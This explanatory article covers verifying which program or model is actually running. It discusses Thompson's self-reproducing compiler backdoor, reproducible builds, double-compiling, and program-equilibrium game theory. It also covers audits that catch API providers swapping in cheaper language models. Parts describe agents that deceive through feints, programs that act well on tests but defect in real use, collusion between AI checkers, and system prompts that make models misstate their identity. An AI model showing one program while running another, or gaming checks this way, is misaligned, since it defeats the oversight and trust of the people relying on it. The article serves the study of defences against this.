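# The grounding problem: can an agent verify that the code or model it is shown is the one actually running?

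## What it takes to know which program is running

A computer runs whatever program its owner loads, and very different programs can look alike to someone at the other end of a network connection. The owner can describe the program, publish its source code (the text that programmers write) or link to the repository that holds it, but none of these proves which code the machine is physically executing. This matters most when software agents make deals, because a program, unlike a human negotiator, can give the other side its own code to read before they agree. The recipient still needs to know how the other system could show what it is running now, and what it will be running when it has to keep its word.

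This is a grounding problem in the sense that someone has to tie a description to a physical machine. It is unrelated to the symbol grounding problem in philosophy and cognitive science, which is about how words get their meaning.

The *prover* claims to run a given program, and the *verifier* checks the claim. The *shown artefact* is the source code, model or description that the prover gives the verifier as an account of what it runs. The *running instance* is the program executing on a particular machine at a particular time.

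### Four claims

Suppose hospitals in Leeds and York each use a software agent to buy supplies. A manufacturer offers a discount on orders of a thousand infusion pumps, more than either hospital needs, so the two agents plan to order 500 each on Friday. If York drops out, Leeds pays the full price. Leeds therefore wants a *commitment* from York, meaning a promise about future conduct that York cannot easily break. On Monday the agents exchange code, and the Leeds agent finds a rule in York's code to order 500 pumps on Friday if the partner's code contains the same rule. Game theorists study such rules under the name of program equilibrium, a stable outcome among programs that read one another before acting. Four things have to be true before Leeds can rely on the rule.

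The *identity claim* is that the code or model running is the one shown, which here means that York's server is running the program in the file Leeds received. The *exclusivity claim* is that the prover runs nothing else that matters to the agreement. York could violate it by running the agreed agent alongside a second program that cancels large orders overnight. The *persistence claim* is that the same program will still be running when the promise falls due, which fails if an administrator in York installs a new version on Wednesday. The *behaviour claim* is that the identified program will act as promised. A bug could make this claim false, as could an input that nobody in Leeds anticipated, such as a price change on Friday morning.

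Evidence for one of these claims is often no evidence for another. York could keep detailed logs of its computation, and Leeds could check them against the code it received. Good logs might convince Leeds that the agreed agent ran, but they would not show that nothing else ran. To rule out other programs, Leeds would need to know how much computing power York has and account for all of it. Persistence requires further evidence, because an inspection on Monday does not show what is running on Friday unless something also prevents changes or reveals them.

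The behaviour claim is much harder to check when the agent is a language model, which is a fairly short program and a very large file of numbers called *weights*. Training produces the weights and no programmer writes them, so Leeds would find no line containing the rule about 500 pumps. In *Joey Marcellino's Shortform*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, Marcellino raised this problem against the common idea that advanced AI systems will cooperate by proving things about each other's source code. If the "source code" is a neural network, formal methods may not apply to it, and the proof may require more computation than is feasible. A reply on the same page questioned whether the most advanced future systems will still be neural networks of this kind. Even if the objection holds, it affects only the behaviour claim, because a verifier can establish that two files of weights are identical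 without understanding either.

### Hashes and signatures

The tool for that comparison is the *hash*, a short fingerprint of a file. A public procedure turns the file into a string of fixed length. Changing a single character produces a very different string, and in practice nobody can construct a different file with the same hash. Hashes work as well for weights as for text, and the hash of a model that fills several disks is no longer than that of an email. Two parties can check whether they hold the same file just by comparing hashes.

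A *digital signature* shows that the holder of a particular secret key signed a particular file. The signer publishes a matching public key and computes the signature from the file's hash and the secret key. Anyone with the public key can then check the signature. Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026), an announcement from the people who prepare releases of that free operating system, is a typical example. Its header names the hash function, SHA-512, and the signature is the block of characters below the text. The check would fail if anyone changed even a comma in the announcement after it was signed.

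Neither tool shows that the contents of the file can be trusted. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* reproduces a warning from the developers of Qubes OS, a security-focused operating system, that correctly signed code can still contain a backdoor. A developer may be malicious, may have given in to blackmail or a warrant, or may be working on a compromised laptop.

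The York hospital can send the Leeds hospital a file with a valid signature and run a different program. Leeds could ask York's server to hash the program it is running and send back the result, but York also controls the software that answers. Since York knows which hash Leeds expects, it can have that software return it.

### Thompson's compiler

In the cases so far, the identity claim could fail only if York was dishonest, but it can also fail when everyone is honest. The simplest worked case of this is more than forty years old.

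A program called a compiler translates source code into a binary, the file of machine instructions that the processor executes. Ken Thompson's Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), showed in three stages that this translation can add behaviour that appears in no source file, not even the compiler's own.

He began with an old programming puzzle: write a program that outputs an exact copy of its own source. Such programs exist, and they can carry any amount of extra text.

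Thompson next showed that a compiler can retain information that is no longer in its source. The C compiler is written in C, so each version compiles the next. His example was the symbol for a vertical tab, a character whose numerical code is 11. To add this symbol to the compiler, a programmer writes 11 into the source and compiles it once. The programmer can then replace the number with the symbol itself. The new source compiles correctly because the existing binary already contains the 11 and copies it into the new binary, as does every later version.

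The last stage replaces the tab with something harmful. Thompson altered the compiler so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, the resulting program also accepted a password known to him. Anyone who glanced at the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added a second alteration, which recognised the compiler's own source and put both alterations back in. After compiling this version once, he could delete both alterations from the source. Using the resulting compiler to recompile itself and the login program from clean source would still produce the backdoor.

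Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He pointed out that he could have used any program that handles other programs, down to a processor's microcode, and that such alterations get harder to detect at lower levels. He credited the idea to an Air Force study of the security of Multics, an earlier operating system. Wheeler attributes that study to Paul Karger and Roger Schell.

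Thompson did build the self-copying compiler, though Wheeler says it was never released to outsiders. A mistake made it grow by one byte each time someone recompiled it. The people using it noticed the growth and tinkered until the self-copying part broke. In 2021 Thompson wrote that he was not sure they had ever realised what was happening. Wheeler says it would be unwise to count on the next attacker making the same mistake, since an attacker can easily test for it.

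Cruder versions of Thompson's attack have done damage. In 2015 attackers persuaded developers to use a counterfeit copy of Xcode, Apple's programming tool, and the security firm FireEye estimated that malicious code ended up in more than 4,000 iPhone and iPad apps. Unlike Thompson's compiler, the counterfeit did not copy itself from one generation of compiler to the next. But the developers could have shown anyone their source code in good faith, and it would not have matched what their customers were running. York could unknowingly mislead Leeds in the same way.

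### Rebuilding from the same source

In the most widely used reply, the author publishes the source and binary, other people compile the source on their own machines, and everyone compares hashes. If an intruder has tampered with the author's build machine, the author's hash will differ from the others. Reproducible Builds' *Definitions*, from the project that coordinates this work, calls a build reproducible if any party with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can recreate the result bit for bit. OpenSSF's *Reproducible Build*, a glossary entry from a foundation for open-source security, reserves "verified" for builds that independent parties have actually reproduced.

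Getting identical bits takes work. *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) lists common causes of differences: compilers that embed the time of day, parallel builds that finish in varying order, and linkers that record the full path of a local folder. One such component anywhere in the chain breaks the guarantee. At least one large project has nevertheless made reproducibility a rule. In May 2026 Debian stopped letting new packages move towards its next release if they cannot be reproduced, and it also began blocking existing packages that stop being reproducible. *Re: bits from the release team* (Gevers, 2026) added soon afterwards that there would be exceptions. Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing* reported that over 98 per cent of packages had been reproduced on each type of processor.

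For years, much of Debian's reproducibility testing consisted of building a package twice in different environments and comparing the results. This shows that the source can produce identical binaries, but not that the file on Debian's download server is one of them. In a talk summarised by Reproducible Builds (2026), the developer Holger Levsen described the move to reproducing the official files themselves, which is the only way rebuilding can reveal a compromised build system.

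Someone also has to do the rebuilding. *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) argues that reproducibility benefits users only when independent verifiers compare the results and package managers or app stores act on them, and very few such verifiers exist. Verifiers also need the source and build details. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) calls a published file verifiable only if an outsider who starts from that file alone can recover enough about its source and build environment to reproduce an equivalent copy. For the hospitals, this means York has to send Leeds the compiler version, libraries and settings as well as its agent's source.

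Rebuilding may not help at all against Thompson's compiler. If every rebuilder uses the same altered compiler, they all get the same altered binary, and the hashes match. *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (2026) reaches this conclusion for a whole operating system. A matching rebuild shows that the build is deterministic, but not that the build environment is free of tampering.

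### Diverse double-compiling

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, worked out a test for that case, starting from an idea that the programmer Henry Spencer had posted in a few sentences in 1998. The tester has a suspect compiler binary, cA, and the source code it supposedly comes from, sA. Some earlier compiler, the parent, supposedly translated sA into cA, and the tester needs the parent's source too, sP. Last comes an unrelated compiler, cT, which Wheeler calls trusted. The test consists of two compilations and a comparison:

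- stage 1 = compile(sP, cT): the trusted compiler translates the parent's source;
- stage 2 = compile(sA, stage 1): the result of stage 1 translates the suspect compiler's source;
- the tester checks whether stage 2 and cA are identical, bit for bit.

The test does not require two different compilers to produce the same binary, which people rightly object never happens. Two C compilers given a program that prints the sum of 2 and 2 will produce different binaries, but both binaries will print 4. A compiler is also a program, and its output is another program. Stage 1 will differ from the original parent binary, but both are translations of sP, so they should emit the same bytes when given sA as input. If cA contains something that sA does not account for, stage 2 will lack it and the comparison will fail.

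The conclusion depends on several assumptions. The parent compiler must be deterministic, and cT must implement the language of sP in the way sP requires. The tester must also have good reason to think that cT, the machine it runs on and the comparison tool contain no hidden alteration that affects this test. cT can still be slow, have bugs elsewhere, or even contain malicious code that affects only other programs. To defeat the test through cT, an attacker would have to plant an alteration with exactly the same effect in every compiler the tester might choose, before the tester chooses. The tester can also write a new compiler and keep it secret.

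Wheeler formally proved that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. The assumptions are usually unproven, so he compares a passed test to proof in a court of law. Further tests with more varied compilers can strengthen it. He ran the procedure on four compilers, including GCC, a large and widely used C compiler, and a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler. The first public use by others that Wheeler knows of was on GNU Mes, a small compiler meant as a starting point for building an entire operating system from source. Its developers rebuilt it on three Linux distributions with three versions of GCC and got identical bits each time. Wheeler welcomed the result but discounted it somewhat because the three systems share many components.

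Passing the test lets the reader treat the source as a true account of the binary. This helps because people can review source code but can hardly review machine instructions. Someone still has to review the source, since it could itself be harmful. The test also requires access to the source, which a company may refuse to give. In that case, Wheeler suggests, an organisation that many people trust could run the test privately and publish the hashes of source and binary. Outsiders would then know that the two correspond without being able to read either, though he concedes that this is much less useful. With a language model, rebuilding and double-compiling can both check the inference program but not the weights, which come out of a training run and have no source text to recompile.

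### From the file to the machine

Suppose York's agent passes all these tests. Leeds has read the source, independent parties have rebuilt the binary, and the compiler has passed double-compiling checks against several other compilers. Leeds now knows a great deal about a file, but not whether York's server is running it.

Wheeler's method assumes that the executable under test is the one actually in use, and he lists breaking that assumption as one way an attacker could defeat it. An operating system can show a clean copy of a program to anyone who inspects it while running a different copy. It can also load the clean file and modify it in memory. To counter the first trick, Wheeler suggests shutting the machine down and reading the file directly from the disk. To counter the second, he proposes widening the test to include the operating system, the start-up software and anything else that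 could interfere, all rebuilt from source, which leaves an attacker fewer places to hide malicious code.

These checks still depend on the hardware. Wheeler thinks double-compiling could extend to chips, but with serious obstacles. Two copies of a binary can be exactly identical, but two real chips always differ in small defects, and a meaningful test of equality might require an electron microscope. Chip designers often have no legal right to see everything on the chips they designed. A result for one chip also doesn't carry over to another from the same batch. In 2016, researchers at the University of Michigan demonstrated a sabotaged processor that, Wheeler notes, a single employee at a chip factory could plant.

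In all these remedies, the verifier has physical access to the machine. An investigator with York's server on a workbench can cut the power, take out the disk and compare hashes. This shows what was on the disk at that time, but not what York installs the next day or runs in another building. Leeds has only a network connection, so anything it learns about the server arrives in a message that York could have written, unless the evidence comes from a part of the machine that York does not control. In remote attestation, for example, the hardware itself signs a report of the software it loaded.

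## Programs that read each other's code before they act

Game theorists have worked out what two parties could gain if each could read the program that will act for the other. Nearly all of this work assumes that the code each program reads is the code that will run, because the rules of the game guarantee it. The work therefore gives an idea of what verification would be worth. More recently, researchers have studied how much of that gain remains if a player can change programs without the other side noticing.

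### The Prisoner's Dilemma with readable programs

The standard test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma. The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld described a version with money in an interview with Filan, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. Two strangers each choose between taking $1 for themselves and giving the other $3. If both give, each gets $3, and if both take, each gets $1. If only one gives, the taker gets $4 and the giver gets nothing. Taking leaves a player $1 better off whatever the other does, so two self-interested players both take and get $1 each, when they could have had $3. Game theorists call giving "cooperating" and taking "defecting". Mutual defection is the only *Nash equilibrium*, meaning a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

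Now suppose each player submits a program that makes the choice, and each program can read the other's source code first. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program equilibrium*, showed that the players can then sustain cooperation with a very short program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, both programs cooperate and each player gets $3. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most $1. Neither player gains by switching, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, even though they play only once and no court enforces an agreement. Preston McAfee had written about the idea in 1984 and Howard in 1988. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium—a program reasoning approach*, credit the original proposal to Howard as well as Tennenholtz.

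Tennenholtz also proved a *folk theorem*, a result that describes all the payoffs an equilibrium can sustain. Using the same device, which rewards a copy and punishes everyone else, players can hold each other to any pair of strategies that gives each of them at least what they could secure against an opponent set on punishing them. The strategies can involve chance. In the dilemma, a player can always secure $1. In Oesterheld's example, one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60 per cent of the time. With the payoffs above, the full-time cooperator averages $1.80 and the part-time cooperator $3.40. Both prefer this to the $1 they would get if the deal broke down. The deal would still hold if the part-time cooperator's rate fell to one third, which would leave the other player with an average of exactly $1. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* describes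 a later extension by Kalai and colleagues to strategies that the players correlate with each other. Readable code can thus enforce many different bargains, including very unequal ones, and the theorem does not determine which to choose.

### Cooperation without identical code

Comparing code for an exact match is fragile because two people who write their programs separately will almost never produce the same text. One may leave an extra space, or write "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate" where the other wrote "if the programs match, cooperate; otherwise defect", and then both programs defect. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call equilibria that depend on an exact match "very brittle". Looser checks of the text can be fooled. Oesterheld recalled an early tournament in which entries searched the opponent's code for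 particular words, and he thought that the winning program contained the words and defected anyway.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, used mathematical proof instead of comparing texts. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study a program of this kind called DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It reads the opponent's source code and searches all proofs of up to k characters for one showing that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. No opponent can exploit DUPOC as long as the proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, because DUPOC cooperates only after proving that the opponent will cooperate.

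When DUPOC meets a copy of itself, both programs cooperate if k is large enough. This is surprising, because each program cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, and the other's choice depends on the same kind of search, so one would expect both searches to fail. The result follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let P be the statement "both programs cooperate". By Löb's theorem, if a proof system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can also prove P. If a proof of P exists, both searches will find it and both programs will cooperate, which makes P true. The proof system can reproduce this reasoning from the text of the two programs, so it can also prove P. Both programs find that proof and cooperate. The original theorem sets no limit on the length of proofs, but Critch showed in 2019 that a version of it still works when each program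 stops searching at some sufficiently large length. The two programs' limits need not be the same.

Small design changes can reverse the outcome. Two copies of CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection") defect against each other, even though CUPOD sounds friendlier than DUPOC. Löb's argument works equally well with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped, so here it produces a proof of defection. The limit on proof length, k characters, also matters. With k = 10, CUPOD cooperates with a program that always defects, because no proof of the opponent's defection fits into ten characters. With k at a billion, it finds the proof and defects. Critch and colleagues argue from such cases that even single games between fully specified programs remain poorly understood.

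*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) seeks cooperation through simulation instead. The obvious program runs the opponent's program and copies its choice, but two such programs would call each other forever. Oesterheld's solution, as he explained it to Filan, is a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates the opponent. Eventually one of the nested simulations cooperates outright, and every program up the chain copies it. This takes about 1/ε steps on average, or around 100 if ε is 1 per cent. Filan found this wasteful, and also objected that the program cooperates with opponents that would have cooperated regardless. Oesterheld was less sure that this second point is a fault, since whoever wrote such an opponent may have had a strategic reason.

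Proof and simulation both help an agent work out how a program will behave from its code, without requiring the code to match a particular text. It is uncertain how well they would work on real systems. Oesterheld asked which programs one can prove things about in practice, and Filan suggested treating the proofs as a stand-in for well-founded beliefs.

### Language models as the programmers

People wrote almost all the programs in this literature until *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), which had language models write them. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner first tested whether models can understand such code. They gave each model the source of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked it to predict which ones would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent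 of the time with comments and revealing class names removed, and 84 per cent with every name in the code scrambled. As a group, the models were less accurate on strategies that involve chance. Newer models would probably score higher, but predictions that are wrong for about one short program in eight are a weak basis for a commitment.

In the main experiment, two agents built on the open-weight model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each pairing played ten matches, each with ten rounds of programming. Before writing a new program, each agent could study the opponent's previous one, and the new program received the opponent's current code as input. The programs played either the Prisoner's Dilemma or the Coin Game, where two players move around a grid and can collect coins at each other's expense. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their score, some to do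 so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped.

The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. Only they often wrote feints, programs that another model, GPT-4o, classified as designed mainly to mislead. The programs made most use of the opponent's code in the first round and later relied more on the history of play. The researchers also calculated which types would spread in a population if higher scores led to more copies. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both the non-deceptive and the deceptive type could persist. In the Coin Game, the plain score-maximisers displaced both, so readable code did not reliably lead to cooperation prevailing, even under favourable conditions.

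The experimenters' software delivered the code, so a deceptive agent could write a program that was hard to interpret, but it could not show one program and run another. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner list this assumption of "perfect transparency" among their study's limitations and say that agents may have less information outside a controlled experiment.

### Who supplies the code

The theorems depend on the same guarantee. Critch and colleagues define each agent with a "source" field that holds "a valid copy" of its code, and the outcome of a game is whatever the two agents do when each receives the other's field. Tennenholtz has the players' programs run on a shared computing device. If that device also passes each program the other's file, the file shown is the file that runs, and the players need to trust only the device. The device would also settle the exclusivity and persistence claims,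 because only the programs' outputs count as moves and both programs run at once.

The two hospitals have no shared device. York's agent runs on York's server, and Leeds has only the file that York sent. Oesterheld's illustration has the same problem. He imagines someone who uses an AI system to manage a charity's donations and tells others which source code it runs. Other charities could read that code and respond to it, but they would be taking the owner's word that the system runs it.

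### When a swap goes unnoticed

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, include in their model the information that programs receive about each other. Their *transparency map* is a function that takes the program one player submits and gives the other player's program a list of probabilities, one for each program the first player might have submitted. With full transparency, the map gives probability 1 to the true program, and the result is the game that Tennenholtz studied. If the map returns the same list whatever is submitted, the programs receive no information about each other, and the result is the ordinary game. Many practical cases lie in between, such as when outsiders can query a model without seeing its weights, or know only which company built it.

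A player has *undetectable deviations* if, for each program they might submit, each input it might receive about the opponent and each possible action, there is a program that looks the same to the opponent and takes that action on that input. By Theorem 2.11 in the paper, if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of the pure program equilibria (those in which players do not randomise over programs) are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

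To prove this, suppose the hospitals' programs are in equilibrium, but York's program takes an action that is not York's best reply to what Leeds's program does. York could then submit a lookalike that takes the better action. Leeds's program would receive the same input, so it would act as before, and York would gain. But York cannot gain by switching programs in an equilibrium, so its action must be a best reply. The same reasoning applies to Leeds, and two actions that are best replies to each other form a Nash equilibrium. Conversely, the players can reproduce any pure Nash equilibrium by submitting programs that ignore their input and always take the equilibrium actions.

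In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one player with undetectable deviations is enough to rule out cooperation. If York has them, it defects in every pure equilibrium. Leeds then defects too, because it would get nothing by cooperating with a defector and can secure at least $1 by submitting a program that always defects.

The paper's example is a player who replaces a cooperative program with an indistinguishable one that defects. Applying the theorem to falsified code is an interpretation that Duclaux and colleagues do not spell out. Suppose York chooses two programs, one to show and one to run, and Leeds learns only about the one York shows. York can keep showing the same file and run anything it likes, so it has an undetectable deviation for every action. Even a flawless proof that York's program will cooperate would apply only to the file Leeds was shown. On this reading, copy-checking, proof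 and simulation cannot sustain cooperation in the dilemma unless Leeds has some evidence about York's machine.

The theorem does not rule out cooperation that is already in both parties' interests. If York has no better offer on Friday and would have to pay full price if it dropped out, it will order the pumps anyway, and the hospitals do not need to exchange code. Reputation or an enforceable contract can have the same effect by changing the payoffs. Falsified code matters when York would profit from breaking the deal and expects no damage to its reputation or penalty under a contract.

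Duclaux and colleagues point out that a player who sees how a program responds to a set of test inputs learns nothing about its responses to others. The program can behave well on the tests and defect in the real interaction, unless it cannot tell the two apart. The same concern applies to statistical tests of hosted language models.

### How much transparency cooperation needs

Duclaux and colleagues also ran experiments on partial transparency, using a library of eight programs that included DUPOC, CUPOD, one program that always cooperates and one that always defects. Each player got 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. When one player defected and the other cooperated, the defector got 3 and the cooperator lost 1.

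The researchers varied transparency, the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. They also used nine levels of caution. A program with caution 0.8 cooperates only if it assigns a probability of at least 0.8 to its opponent being one it would cooperate with if it knew the opponent's identity. One family of signals made programs that behaved alike look similar, and another did the same for programs with similar code. For each combination, the researchers found all the equilibria. They also simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs became more common.

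Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency increased. At caution 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection when transparency was 0.47, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. At caution 0.5, the threshold was only 0.14 for signals based on behaviour and 0.07 for signals based on code. Programs with caution 1, which cooperate only if they are certain, needed full transparency. Below the threshold, populations settled into mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges where they cycled without settling. The outcomes of a few match-ups depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs. If the assumed answer is wrong, full cooperation still occurs at high transparency, but no longer above a single threshold.

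The signals in these experiments are vague but honest. A program's signal always depends on what the program really is, so no player can run the always-defecting program while sending DUPOC's signal, which is what York does when it shows one file and runs another. The numbers therefore don't show how accurate a verification scheme must be. Duclaux and colleagues also don't consider more cooperation good in every setting. Their main concern is that AI systems meant to check one another might collude instead, and a designer of such systems may want to keep transparency low.

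### How good a check has to be

A simple calculation, which does not come from any of these papers, covers a player who shows false code. It uses the earlier game with payoffs of $3, $1, $4 and nothing. Each player shows a cooperative program and checks whether the other is really running the program they showed. If the check raises an alarm, the checking player's program defects.

A cheat shows the cooperative program but runs one that always defects. The check catches the cheat with probability d, in which case both sides defect and the cheat gets $1. Otherwise the cheat gets $4. Cheating therefore pays 4 − 3d dollars on average.

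Two honest players would get $3 each if the checks never made mistakes. Suppose each check wrongly flags an honest player with probability f, independently of the other. A false alarm against a player costs that player the $3 gift. A false alarm against the partner earns the player $1, because the player's own program then takes the dollar. An honest player therefore gets an average of 3 − 3f + f = 3 − 2f dollars.

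Cooperation holds only if cheating pays no more than honesty, which requires

d ≥ (1 + 2f)/3.

With no false alarms, the check has to catch a third of cheats. If it wrongly flags 10 per cent of honest players, it has to catch 40 per cent of cheats, and if it wrongly flags 25 per cent, it has to catch half. A check that flags honest players and cheats equally often is useless, even if it flags everyone, because then nobody cooperates.

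One in three is a low threshold because a successful cheat gains only $1 over an honest player, while a cheat who fails loses $2. If defecting against a cooperator paid $10 instead of $4, the check would have to catch seven cheats in nine, even with no false alarms. The probability d also has to be the rate at which the check catches the best available forgery. A check that catches most clumsy cheats is little use if York can find out which method it misses.

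### Noisy and costly checks

The calculation assumes that players act on an alarm. In 1995 the economist Kyle Bagwell showed why they might ignore it, and how slight noise can then eliminate the advantage of moving first. Savani and von Stengel (2014) work through a numerical example of his argument in *Game Theory Explorer*. A leader chooses top or bottom, and a follower chooses left or right. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

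| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Bottom | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the leader and the follower choose at the same time, the leader plays bottom, which gives the leader more whatever the follower does. The follower's best reply is to play right, and both get 4. If the follower can see the leader's move before choosing, the leader does better by playing top, because the follower then plays left and the leader gets 5.

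Suppose the follower misreads the leader's move 1 per cent of the time. If the leader is certain to play top, a follower who sees bottom should assume it has misread the move and play left anyway. But if the follower always plays left, the leader can switch to bottom and get nearly 6. The only equilibrium without randomisation is therefore the one in which both get 4. Verification can fail in the same way. If nobody ever cheats, every alarm is false, so a partner has good reason to ignore alarms, and then cheating becomes safe. This is less of a problem in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player loses nothing by defecting after an alarm. It is serious when responding would hurt the partner, for instance if Leeds would have to cancel an order for pumps that it still needs.

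Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in 1997 that such games also have an equilibrium with randomisation that stays close to the original outcome when the noise is small. In the numerical case, the leader plays top 99 per cent of the time and bottom 1 per cent. When the follower observes bottom, the leader's real move is equally likely to be top or bottom, so the follower is indifferent between left and right. The follower then plays right slightly more than half the time, which makes the leader indifferent too. The payoffs are about 4.99 and 2.01, compared with 5 and 2 in the original outcome. So noise need not destroy the value of a commitment, but the follower has reason to take an observation of bottom seriously only because the leader sometimes plays it. The equilibrium in which both get 4 still exists, as does a third with payoffs close to 4 each.

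Checks that cost money lead to a similar pattern. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) imagine that Alice is considering letting an AI system from a company called Bobble manage her $100,000 savings. An honest system would earn $50,000 for the two to split. A dishonest one would take all $150,000 for Bobble. Bobble shares some of the system's code, and Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run it in isolation and see what it would do. If she always paid, Bobble would have no reason to cheat, and she would be wasting her money. In the equilibrium where they do business, Alice runs the check five times out of six and Bobble cheats 7 per cent of the time. Compared with no deal, Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000.

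This result holds only if the system doesn't notice that it is being tested, or can't react if it does. The program Alice tests must also be the one that will manage her savings. In the model, a simulation shows what the system will do in the real game, but in practice a company could give her programmer one version and run another.

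## Hosted language models that may not be the model advertised

Most people who use a large language model never hold a copy of it. They send text to a provider's computers through an *API*, an interface that lets one program call another, and receive text in return. The provider shows them only a name, such as GPT-5 or Llama-3 70B. The two hospitals may well be in the same position. If York's agent sends its questions to a hosted model, York can give Leeds all of the agent's code in good faith without knowing which model answers.

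A provider can save money by answering requests with a cheaper model than the one it advertises. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists the possible substitutes: a smaller model from the same family, a model from another family, a retrained variant, or a *quantized* copy, which stores each weight with less precision and so takes up less memory. A provider may also redirect requests because one model is overloaded, which isn't fraud but still gives the buyer the wrong model.

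### Testing from text alone

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and usually picks each one at random from probabilities it has computed. The same model therefore gives different answers to the same prompt, and a buyer has to compare distributions of answers. Let P(y | x) be the probability that the advertised model answers prompt x with text y, and let Q(y | x) be the same probability for the model behind the API. The null hypothesis, which the test tries to reject, is that the provider is honest:

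Q(y | x) = P(y | x) for every prompt x.

The alternative is that P and Q differ for some prompts. If the provider always uses a smaller or compressed model, Q is that model's distribution, R. The provider can also answer only a share s of requests with the substitute, which gives a mixture:

Q = (1 − s)P + sR.

To test this, the buyer needs answers that certainly come from P. For an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights, the buyer can run a copy or pay someone trustworthy to run one. For a closed model, the only source is the developer's own service. The buyer can compare a reseller's answers with that service's, but can check the developer's service only against that service's earlier answers.

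Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, built a test that needs only text. It goes as follows:

1. Collect several answers to each prompt from the reference copy, and as many from the API.
2. Measure how similar two answers to the same prompt are by counting the positions at which they have the same token.
3. Take the average similarity of two reference answers, add the average similarity of two API answers, and subtract twice the average similarity of a reference answer and an API answer. The result estimates the *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD.
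4. Put all the answers into one pool, relabel them at random as "reference" or "API", and compute the MMD again. Repeat this many times.
5. Reject the null hypothesis if the real MMD is larger than all but a few per cent of the shuffled ones.

Suppose a prompt calls for a one-word answer, yes or no. The advertised model outputs yes 90 per cent of the time and the served model 60 per cent. Two answers from the advertised model agree with probability 0.82, two from the served model with probability 0.52, and one from each with probability 0.58. The MMD is 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18. If both models output yes 90 per cent of the time, all three probabilities would be 0.82 and the MMD would be zero. In a real test the estimate is never exactly zero, and the shuffling in step 4 shows how large it gets by chance alone.

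Gao and colleagues tested their method on quantized models and on models with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the text. With 25 prompts from Wikipedia and ten answers to each, its median *power*, the share of real differences it detects, was 77.4 per cent. It detected every swap between unrelated models and about three quarters of the swaps between close relatives in the Llama family.

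They then ran an early, broad audit of the market. In the summer of 2024 they tested 31 *endpoints* (one model at one provider), covering four of Meta's open-weight Llama models at nine companies. They accepted both full-precision weights and a common half-precision version as honest, but still flagged 11 of the 31. Perplexity failed on all four models and Amazon on three of its four, while Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI and says that no provider saw the results before publication. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

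A flag shows that the answers differ from the reference, but not why. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo is, which could suggest a different model. But its answers were also less varied than the reference answers, and a provider could reduce variety with the genuine weights by changing how it picks tokens.

### Compressed models and mixed answers

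Cai and colleagues tested the known methods against a provider that wants to hide a substitution, whereas Gao and colleagues did not assume that anyone was trying to beat their test.

Cai and colleagues first tried classifiers trained to recognise an author's style. Earlier researchers had used such classifiers to tell unrelated language models apart with about 98 per cent accuracy, and different sizes of the same model with about 80 per cent. Cai and colleagues trained four kinds of classifier to distinguish four models from their quantized copies, using 10,000 training texts per version. Accuracy was between 48 and 52 per cent in every case, no better than guessing.

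Asking the model what it is does not work much better. Models often named their family or developer correctly, but they correctly answered questions about their size or compression less than 5 per cent of the time. The provider can also place hidden instructions, called a system prompt, ahead of the user's text. When the researchers told Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models "You are LLaMA, an AI assistant developed by Meta AI", the models identified themselves by name much less accurately, though Mistral's model sometimes contradicted the instruction.

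Standard exams were little help in detecting compressed models. On a widely used test of general knowledge, Llama-3 70B scored 78.2 per cent and its quantized copy scored 77.8. A provider that doesn't disclose its *temperature*, the setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is, can blame bigger gaps on that setting, since a high temperature also lowers scores.

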